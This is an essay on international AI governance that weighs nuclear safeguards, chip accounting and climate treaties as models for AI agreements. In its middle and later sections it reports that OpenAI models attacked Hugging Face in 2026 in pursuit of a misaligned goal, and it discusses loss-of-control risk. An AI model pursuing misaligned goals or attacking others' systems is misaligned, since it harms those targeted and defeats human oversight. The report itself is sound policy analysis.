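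Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty appears to make states less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Many members never wanted a bomb, so simply comparing them with non-members would exaggerate the treaty's effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found an effect. Their result covers the whole treaty, including the promise not to build weapons and the access to civilian nuclear technology, so it does not show what inspections achieve by themselves.

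The International Atomic Energy Agency's resources suggest that its inspectors could not physically prevent much. The United States and China together owe about $250 million, or 45% of the agency's annual budget, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). That implies a total budget of about $550 million, a little more than a third of which goes to safeguards. The article counts about 800 inspectors, but that probably includes all safeguards staff, and only about 300 regularly inspect sites. In 2024 they made just over 3,000 inspections at about 1,300 facilities, an average of fewer than three per facility.

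Such a small force can raise an alarm if plant operators keep honest accounts most of the time and other governments share what their satellites and spies discover. A state considering cheating then has to weigh the risk of being caught, and its neighbours have less reason to build a bomb out of fear. North Korea's neighbours learned that none of this works if powerful governments ignore the alarm.

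Member states can also weaken the International Atomic Energy Agency just by paying their dues late. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, warned in June 2026 that the agency would soon be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments. The United States and China have both increasingly paid late. A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years in arrears.

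## Is AI enough like nuclear technology for the comparison to guide policy?

Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than President Kennedy feared, and International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections may be part of the reason. That record has led many people to propose a similar agency for AI. The proposal makes sense only if AI shares the features that made the nuclear system work.

### A test for analogies

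In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse explained how to check a comparison by sorting features into three groups: those the two things share, those in which they differ, and those not yet known to be shared. For example, physicists once pictured gas molecules as billiard balls. Both move and collide, but only the balls have colours. The features in the third group made the comparison useful because they suggested properties of gases that physicists could test.

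A long list of similarities proves little. The Earth and the Moon are both rocky spheres lit by the Sun, but that doesn't show the Moon has life, because it lacks the air and liquid water that life on Earth depends on. Hesse therefore asked whether the shared features helped cause the result in the familiar case, and whether any known difference removes something that result depends on.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists ten similarities and ten differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Several of the similarities, such as catastrophic risk and arms races, explain why people want to control both technologies, but not why nuclear control partly succeeded. Some of the differences are also irrelevant to whether control can work. For example, AI can resemble human intelligence, but that has little bearing on whether an inspector can find a hidden data centre.

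### The call for an "IAEA for AI"

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the best-known proposal in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human-level systems. Any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

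The three men thought that tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. Companies could adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them. Models below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The agency would focus on risks to human survival and leave each country to decide other questions, such as what an AI may say.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants international rules for a similar reason. He told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that AI systems can spread around the world from wherever someone builds them. In another interview he held up the IAEA as an example, according to *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn.

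The companies' more recent plans draw on other regulators. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes Hassabis's proposal for a testing body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Both men want the United States in charge. Hassabis calls his plan a starting point for international standards, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* casts doubt on whether China would heed an American body.

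On 21 September 2026, OpenAI also asked the United States to lead a coalition on global AI standards (Ruberry, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, 2026). Two days later, Altman asked the UN Security Council for international standards, quick incident reports and secure channels for sharing them. President Trump had told the UN the day before that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). An agency with real inspection powers would need American consent, because several of the leading companies are American.

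### Are chips like uranium?

The case for the comparison depends heavily on advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips and nuclear material both have civilian and military uses, are expensive, come in countable quantities and pass through a few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

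Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks the computing supply chain is much easier to monitor than the nuclear one. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* he contrasts one TSMC and one ASML with nine nuclear powers. This compares suppliers with countries that already have the weapon. It would be fairer to count the countries that can enrich uranium, but there are more than ten, so the comparison would still support his conclusion.

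Inspectors would also avoid the measurement errors that occur in plutonium accounting, because chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips at one site but has secretly moved 1,000 and left dummies in their place. An inspector who tests 300 chips at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the company has moved only 100, the inspector must test about 3,000 to have the same chance.

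Small losses may also matter less for chips than for plutonium. Horowitz and Kahn object to the nuclear comparison partly because a single crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. But this difference makes chips easier to account for. Losing 8 kg of plutonium could create a new nuclear power, while 100 missing chips would add little to a country that already has thousands.

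Hidden chips are the larger problem. They are not radioactive, so border detectors cannot pick them up, and they leave no particles for inspectors to collect. Smugglers have already taken large numbers to China. The biggest data centres use too much electricity to hide easily, but Brundage expects inspectors could track the ten largest far more easily than the hundred or thousand largest.

Counting chips also does not reveal what a company has trained on them. An inspector can count centrifuges without being as skilled as the engineers who built them. But judging what an AI model can do may require an inspector as capable as the model or its developers, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

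*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, a missile that looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could distinguish them by measuring radiation. Researchers have no comparably reliable instrument for telling a dangerous AI model from a safe one.

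### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, examined how scholars use the comparison. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their references. She included only works that focused on AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She left out those that barely engaged with nuclear history or theory, and those that made no recommendations.

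The 43 works covered four problems. Some covered the early years of a transformative technology, when scientists could foresee a bomb but governments had no rules for it. Others covered rivalry between states, international institutions and agreements, or domestic safety regulation. Hatz found the studies of domestic safety the most optimistic, because they could draw on tested methods from nuclear power and aviation.

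Supporters and critics often argue over whether the two technologies are similar enough to share institutions. Hatz's main finding is that many scholars use the comparison in ways that don't require close similarity, such as borrowing concepts. Stafford and colleagues combined models of arms races and patent races, and found that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted nuclear deterrence into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each state refrains from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage it.

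Scholars also draw warnings from nuclear history. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He concluded that a leading AI project could not count on secrecy to give it time for safety work at the end, since its rivals would be close behind. The Baruch Plan is a warning against asking rivals to accept one country's permanent lead.

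Bold plans from the 1940s can also make new ones easier to discuss. Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's idea of international control. They also proposed an "NPT+", which would allow a limited spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use and share its benefits.

Hatz makes a good case that the comparison is useful to researchers, but she does not show that policies based on it would work. Her selection rules favoured scholars who saw something to learn from nuclear history, so the 43 works she selected are a poor guide to how many experts accept the comparison. Even in this group, most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stressed its limits, and many authors opposed copying any single institution directly.

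### Six objections and their replies

Horowitz and Kahn's first objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses in almost every industry. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons are by far the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics. But an agency would not have to supervise every use of AI. IAEA safeguards cover uranium and plutonium but not most of the radioactive substances that hospitals use, and OpenAI's proposal likewise exempts weaker models.

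That answers the objection about an agency's workload, but not the one about what its members would have to give up. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power, but a country that gives up the most capable AI might also lose medical research, economic growth and military strength.

The ease of copying AI models is a harder objection for supporters of the comparison to answer. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove its safety training. Supporters can reply that knowledge of nuclear weapons spread too, but A. Q. Khan's customers still needed uranium and a great deal of industrial skill to build them.

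A stolen AI model is closer to a finished weapon than to a blueprint, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Chip controls therefore work best before anyone publishes or steals a dangerous model. Hassabis warned in July 2026 that dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be in open-source models within 18 months, where no government could control them.

Private companies also lead AI development. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. This differs from nuclear development in the 1940s, but the difference matters less for inspections. Private utilities run nuclear reactors in Japan, and IAEA inspectors visit them under an agreement with the Japanese government. The Outer Space Treaty likewise makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. The export order against Anthropic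 in June 2026 showed how quickly a government can take a company's model offline.

Critics often add that AI, unlike nuclear technology, has no clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Klyman and Piliero overstate this contrast when they say that reprocessing plutonium has no peaceful purpose, since France reprocesses used fuel for its power reactors. A centrifuge that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb.

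In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes that most proliferation crises centred on disagreements about where the line was. Governments negotiated the thresholds and adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. For instance, the threshold for highly enriched uranium is 20%, well below the roughly 90% that weapon designers prefer.

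Röhrlich shows that the lack of an obvious line is no reason to give up on governing AI. But once negotiators had drawn the nuclear lines, laboratories could measure whether a uranium sample was enriched above 20%. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is also a negotiated number, and officials can estimate whether a model exceeds it. It is a much rougher guide to danger than the enrichment limit, because a later model may do the same harm with less training.

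Researchers also dispute how dangerous AI is. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) found "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) argued that states won't act together until they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible.

The evidence of danger has grown since then. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and in September Amodei told the Security Council that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Together, the attack and the warning make it harder to dismiss loss of control as hypothetical, though neither proves that AI could cause extinction.

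Röhrlich also rejects the simple account in which Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the bomb's spread. Governments took more than a decade to create the first international nuclear authority, and several leading figures doubted that anyone could stop the spread. Disagreement about AI in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that an agreement is impossible.

Stewart still has a point, because fear alone did not produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the bomb's spread. They think the major powers have no similar understanding of what stability would mean for AI.

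The last objection is that better algorithms weaken any limit on compute. Horowitz and Kahn make this argument but don't measure the effect. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 4,400 in three years. The margin of error on the halving time runs from five to 14 months, which gives a range of roughly 700 to 17,000 chips.

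Nuclear technology became more efficient too, and centrifuges made small, hidden enrichment plants possible. But a bomb still needed kilograms of uranium or plutonium. A fixed limit on chips would lose its value much faster, so an agency would have to keep lowering it and inspect more sites each time. The controls could still delay the spread of the newest capabilities, which will probably still need the largest data centres. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can gain time, and they think governments should decide how to use it.

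### What Iran adds

An AI agency could have excellent inspectors and still fail to keep the peace. Brundage thinks it would need access to data centres and a reputation for neutral, expert judgement. He wrote that the IAEA largely had comparable access and such a reputation, and that nobody really doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". The IAEA's access in Iran had been far from complete since 2021, but the June 2025 attacks did not result from a dispute about whether Iran had enriched uranium, since Iran had declared most of its stock.

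According to Brundage, American and Israeli officials apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Inspectors cannot measure intentions the way they measure uranium. Brundage expects similar gaps in AI, where inspectors might know the location of every large data centre and still miss that a company has switched off an important safety feature because it slowed research.

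They might also have too little time. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that diplomats would have time to respond to a violation. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or minutes, though others could take months. He suggests that AI auditors might eventually watch for fast changes, but says nobody knows how well this would work.

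Brundage still favours an AI agency. Most governments don't want terrorists to get biological weapons or AI to escape human control, so they might accept minimum standards to prevent both. Inspections could then assure each government that its rivals were taking basic precautions. Governments would still have to decide what to do about one that refused to take part.

### Which nuclear lessons survive?

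Hesse's test turns on the features that helped nuclear control work. The table compares them with AI.

| What helped nuclear control | Is AI alike? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Every bomb needs scarce material | Partly: large models need scarce chips, but the number falls over time | Count chips at large sites and update the threshold |
| Nuclear material leaves traces | No, though large sites use a lot of power | Expect to miss small hidden sites |
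| The finished product is hard to copy | No | Act before release or theft |
| Members could give up bombs but keep nuclear power | Unknown: limits on AI could cost them much more | Offer access to AI in return |
| Rival powers wanted to limit the spread | Unknown | Start with small, reciprocal steps |

The nuclear comparison is most useful for chip accounting, because chips are scarce, expensive and countable, the same features that make nuclear accounting work. Chip accounting can support an agreement about the largest data centres for as long as the most capable models depend on them. It cannot establish that a country has no dangerous AI, so AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's "broader conclusion" about a whole country.

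The nuclear lesson about striking bargains in stages also applies to AI. The order of steps in the Baruch Plan would have deterred any weaker rival, whatever the technology. The United States and China could instead begin by exchanging lists of their largest data centres, then allow a few spot checks, and discuss limits on training only if those went well. Each side would reveal something at every step, and either could stop without having given up its whole advantage.

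The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange of restraint for access may also carry over, though this is less certain. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz reviews, would have member states regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and jointly restrict chip sales to non-members. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that states, not the IAEA, apply export controls, so an AI agency would depend on its members to restrict chip sales. Countries without frontier AI companies might also want firmer guarantees than the nuclear treaty's promise of disarmament.

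### Do the critics overstate their case?

Some critics of the comparison reject more of it than their arguments justify. Horowitz and Kahn say that AI has no equivalent of uranium that a group of countries could withhold, but they also describe how few companies can make advanced chips. Their evidence of smuggling shows that chip controls leak, but nuclear export controls also leaked and still delayed some weapons programmes. Afina and Lewis conclude that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI. Their conclusion is convincing for the laboratory analysis of particles but much less so for counting chips in a declared building.

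The critics' preferred models are analogies too. Afina and Lewis suggest the Food and Drug Administration, and Horowitz and Kahn add the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. Drugs and aircraft can't be downloaded, so if the ease of copying software rules out the nuclear model, it also counts against these two.

Klyman and Piliero think the nuclear approach as a whole would fail, but they still recommend one nuclear precedent, the sharing of safety technology between rivals. The United States, for example, told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Ding, whose study of such exchanges is also in Hatz's review, cautions that rivals need more trust when the safety technology is complex, because each risks exposing sensitive information about its own systems.

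Supporters have added to the confusion by using "IAEA for AI" to mean anything from a register of data centres to a body that blocks dangerous models. The name also suggests inspectors who can detect hidden work by its traces. Horowitz and Kahn fear that the comparison will inflate expectations and take time from more practical agreements. This concern is strongest for a global agency that would certify models as safe, since nobody yet has a reliable way to do that. A register of the largest data centres would need much less new science, and governments could try it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

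## What does climate cooperation show about agreements on AI?

Nuclear safeguards check whether treaty members are cheating, but climate agreements have trouble getting states to accept costly duties in the first place. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while the benefit spreads around the world. Other countries can therefore benefit without paying, which economists call free riding. AI safety may have the same problem, because a country that makes its companies test their models carefully also protects people in other countries.

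### Why a treaty may keep only three members

No authority can force a state to join a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if no member would do better by leaving. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett worked out how many members such a treaty can keep.

Suppose there are ten identical states. Cutting pollution costs a state 2.5 and gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. No state would act alone, because it would pay 2.5 to receive 1. If all ten act, each receives 10, pays 2.5 and is left with 7.5. But a state that does nothing while the other nine act receives 9 and pays nothing.

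The nine could threaten to stop if anyone left. Nobody would believe them, because each would be giving up 6.5 to punish one defector.

The threat is believable in a group of three. Each member receives 3, pays 2.5 and keeps 0.5. If one leaves, the other two would each pay 2.5 for a benefit of 2, so they stop and the leaver gets nothing. In a group of four, the remaining three would carry on, so a member can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 3 by leaving. Only the group of three is stable. It produces a total gain of 22.5 for the ten states, out of a possible 75, and the seven outsiders get most of it.

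In Barrett's model, the size of the stable group is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. If the cost rose to 9.5, all ten states would stay in because the treaty would collapse if any one of them left, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett concluded that a treaty can keep all of the world's 200 or so countries only when they have little to gain from it.

This result holds even if every member keeps every promise. Barrett therefore thought deterring free riders was a bigger problem than catching cheats. The model leaves out important differences between states. For example, a large country receives more of the benefit of its own action and may act alone. Barrett (2000) also thought negotiators could often do better than their record suggests, and blamed the record partly on a poor understanding of the problem.

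### Penalties for staying outside

A state that leaves a group of four or more saves 2.5 and loses 1, so it gains 1.5. A penalty of at least 1.5 on outsiders removes that gain and makes full membership stable (at exactly 1.5, a state is indifferent and is assumed to join). The members must also be willing to impose the penalty. Polluting more to punish an outsider would hurt the members too, but a tariff on the outsider's goods can bring them revenue.

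William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) proposes that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations of 15 regions, most regions joined at tariffs of a few per cent when the carbon price was $25 a tonne. At $100 a tonne, far fewer joined even with a 10% tariff. A club can thus enforce a modest obligation more easily than a demanding one. Outsiders might also retaliate with their own tariffs, which would make the penalty expensive for members.

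### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined. Chemical companies developed substitutes, which made it cheaper to comply. Poorer countries got extra time and, from 1991, money from a special fund.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gases but did not penalize countries that stayed out. In its first period, 2008 to 2012, 35 countries committed to cutting emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. The United States never ratified it, and developing countries, including China, had no targets.

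Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and reports on its progress. Nearly every country joined, but the agreement has no penalty for a weak target or for leaving. The United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026.

| Agreement | Duty | Pressure on outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | Phase out listed chemicals | Trade restrictions | About 99% phased out; ozone layer recovering |
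| Kyoto | Binding limits for richer countries | None | Members complied; world emissions rose |
| Paris | Self-chosen targets and regular reports | None | Near-universal membership; projected warming lower but still well above the goal |

Kyoto's record fits Barrett's argument well. The countries that stayed in met their targets, some of them by buying credits, while the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Canada, which was going to miss its target by a wide margin, announced in 2011 that it would leave. When a treaty allows withdrawal, a state that cannot comply can leave instead.

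The effect of the Paris Agreement is harder to judge. The agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under existing policies, down from projections of 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement. Some of that improvement would have happened without a treaty, because solar panels and batteries became much cheaper.

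The Montreal Protocol was the clear success, but it addressed an easier problem. Barrett pointed out that a CFC ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. In the example above, this is like cutting the cost of action from 2.5 to 0.9, so that each state gains by acting whatever the others do. The treaty still needed a fund to bring in poorer countries and trade measures to stop production from moving to countries outside it. For AI, the closest equivalent of a CFC substitute would be a safety method so cheap that companies would adopt it without being told to.

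### How governments approve climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988, supplies the scientific basis for climate negotiations. It assesses published research and does none of its own. Its sixth round of reports, from 2015 to 2023, involved more than 700 selected authors and thousands of reviewers, according to *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025).

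Governments first agree on the outline of an IPCC report. Scientists then write the drafts, and experts and governments comment on them. The scientists must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts (IPCC, 2024).

At the end, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. According to another IPCC (2024) fact sheet, they also accept the full report, but without discussing each line. The report's authors attend to make sure changes to the summary are consistent with the chapters.

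*Governmental Approval* (De Pryck, 2022) describes how governments approve a summary. Delegates usually spend a week on it, amending the text in tracked changes while the authors respond from a podium. They cannot normally change a statement without the authors' consent. If a dispute drags on, it moves to a smaller group co-chaired by a delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The chair takes silence as agreement. If no compromise emerges, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or agree to delete the passage.

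In 2014 several governments objected to a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income, and to a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, because both could affect the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. The philosopher John Broome, an author in that round, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice but compromised after the authors threatened to resign. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia later weakened the summary of the sixth round's final report.

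In return, governments usually do not dispute an approved summary in later climate negotiations, as Buck and colleagues point out. But approving a summary does not commit them to act on it. After approving a 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the Trump administration said on the record that it did not endorse all the findings.

Governments also control the timetable, and since 2024 they have failed six times to agree when to publish the next three reports. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) explains that one group wants all three in time for the global stocktake in 2028, when countries will review their progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the loudest supporters of a later date for the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions.

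Supporters of a later schedule have a reasonable argument about quality. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so publishing in time for the stocktake would give them less than three years (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). Even the fastest of the four schedules under discussion in October would deliver the last report in September 2028, three months after the stocktake's technical phase ends. Delay also suits countries that would rather not face new findings during the final negotiations.

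On 4 December 2026 governments agreed on the IPCC's budget for 2027 but put off talks on the timetable for its seventh assessment (AR7) until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group writing the assessment's report on climate science, told Le Figaro that the work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

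### Two scientific reports on AI

AI has two international scientific assessments, and governments do not approve the text of either. Britain commissioned one of them, the International AI Safety Report, after hosting a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated advisers for its second edition, but the experts writing it had "full discretion" over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

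That report, published in February 2026, found that AI was advancing faster than many experts had expected and that methods for managing its risks were improving but still inadequate. The United States backed the first report but declined to back the second. The project also issues shorter updates, such as the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) on safeguards and risk management. The project relies heavily on one government, since UK AISI hosts its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

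The UN General Assembly created the other body, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The expert panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. Its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the OpenAI models that had attacked Hugging Face. According to the brief, the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

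The standing of the UN's AI panel is still unsettled. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recounts its creation in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence it. The founding resolution left the panel's procedures vague, and four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies.

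| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final say over the text | Governments and authors, for summaries | Independent experts | Independent experts |
| Usual cycle | Five to seven years | About a year, with updates | A year, with briefs |
| Latest step | 2027 budget, December 2026 | Second report, February 2026 | Brief on Hugging Face, September 2026 |

### The case for an "IPCC for AI"

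*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) recommended two separate reports before the UN decided how its panel would work. The UN would run a slow, broad process in which governments helped shape the conclusions, as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would publish a faster annual report on the most advanced systems. The UN instead chose speed and independence for its panel, so there are now two expert-led reports. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Neither gives governments the sense of ownership that comes from approving a text.

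If governments helped write an assessment of AI, their sense of ownership could matter in negotiations. A government that had approved a sentence about the dangers of a certain kind of model would find it awkward to deny those dangers a year later. Officials would also learn about the subject while arguing over the text, and countries with no testing centre of their own would get an assessment they had helped to write.

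The obvious objection to scientific panels is that they are too slow for AI. The UN panel found that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, complexity grows three- to eightfold in a year and more than a thousandfold in a six-year IPCC cycle. Short briefs can help, and the one on Hugging Face came out about two months after the attack became public. But briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, so mistakes are more likely to go uncaught.

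Companies also hold much of the evidence. Climate scientists can launch their own satellites, but outsiders cannot study an unreleased model without its owner's permission. Pouget and colleagues note that much of the newest data is proprietary and that commercial interests could influence what companies share. Unless governments passed on information that they can legally demand, as the EU can, a scientific panel would often be summarising what companies had decided to publish.

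Political control of an AI report could be worse than at the IPCC, because the states with the most influence over the text would also be home to the leading companies. An American or Chinese delegate might want to delete a finding about a domestic company's models. Supporters of government approval can reply that when diplomats weaken the IPCC's summary, the full report remains available. Governments already influence expert-led reports through money and appointments, and line-by-line approval at least forces them to object in front of the authors and other delegates.

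A consensus can also hide disagreement. Researchers differ widely on the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and a sentence acceptable to all of them may convey little. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, sees this problem in the UN panel's agreed definition of AI, which omits the people who develop and train the systems. A report could instead publish the range of estimates and the assumptions behind them. The 2024 interim version of the first International AI Safety Report did some of this by recording the Irish adviser's complaint that its tone was "excessively negative".

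Even a good scientific report may change little. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and emissions have risen a great deal since then. By contrast, governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. There was already good evidence that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and sharing that evidence probably helped governments agree. But governments can accept a report's findings about a danger and still disagree about who should pay to reduce it.

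### How far does the climate comparison hold?

The test for analogies applied earlier to nuclear weapons gives critics strong grounds to doubt that climate agreements are a good model for AI.

Scientists can measure greenhouse gases and CFCs in the air without the polluter's cooperation. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions had fallen again by 2019. Air sampling can't show whether an AI model is unsafe, so an agreement on AI safety would need other ways to check compliance.

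Speed also matters more for AI agreements than for climate agreements. Carbon dioxide builds up over decades, so a country that joins a climate agreement five years late can still do a lot of good. An AI agreement that took five years to negotiate might regulate models that nobody used any more.

Partial membership may also achieve less in an agreement on AI than in one on climate. Warming slows if nine of ten states cut their emissions, but if just one of ten developers publishes the weights of a dangerous model, anyone can download it, even if the other nine protect theirs.

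Defenders of the comparison can argue that agreement is easier on AI than on climate because fewer actors are involved. Almost every household and factory uses energy, while the few frontier AI companies are mostly in the United States and China. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation if both gain from it, so an AI agreement could start with very few members. Defenders can also say that critics judge climate cooperation only by Kyoto and Paris and overlook Montreal, which had real penalties and which its members repeatedly tightened as the science improved.

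The critics' best reply is that AI could give one country a lasting lead over its rivals, whereas burning more coal only gives it cheaper energy. Many governments think the country with the most capable AI would gain military and economic power over the others. If they are right, an agreement between two countries could be harder to reach than Barrett's model suggests, because each would care about its position relative to the other as well as its own gain.

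### Free riding, a race or a coordination problem?

The right remedy depends on what each government would do if it trusted the others to be careful. A free rider would let the others pay for safety research and then use their results. A government in a race would exploit the others' caution to get ahead. A government in a coordination problem would be careful too, because it hurries only out of fear that the others are hurrying.

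Whether two countries face a race or a coordination problem can depend on a single payoff. Suppose each country gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both rush, and a country that is careful while the other rushes gets 0. If a country that rushes alone gets 4, each does better by rushing whatever the other does, so neither can rely much on the other's promise to be careful. A penalty of more than 1 for rushing would make caution the better choice.

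Now suppose rushing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because an unsafe system would probably also harm the country that built it. Each country then prefers to be careful if it is more than 50% confident that the other will be. It needs good evidence about what the other is doing, but no penalty for rushing.

AI safety involves all three problems. Research on testing methods invites free riding, since any developer can use published results. The remedy is shared funding, as under the Montreal Protocol, and a few rich countries could cover the cost even if others contributed nothing. Agreeing on a common format for incident reports is closer to a pure coordination problem, because every regulator benefits from using the same one. The contest to build the most capable model looks most like a race, at least to governments that expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage.

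A club could help with the race, but mainly by influencing countries that are not leading it. Members could withhold advanced chips or market access from a country that refused basic safety rules, as "Chips for Peace" proposes. That might persuade a country that buys its chips abroad, but it would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips, and China is trying to make its own. The penalty would also have to exceed what a country expected to gain by winning the race, which could be far more than any tariff would cost it.

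More openness can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can gain speed by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger increased when teams knew more about one another's capabilities, because a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to skimp on safety. The model is simple, but the result suggests that countries should exchange evidence of their precautions before they exchange details of their AI systems' capabilities.

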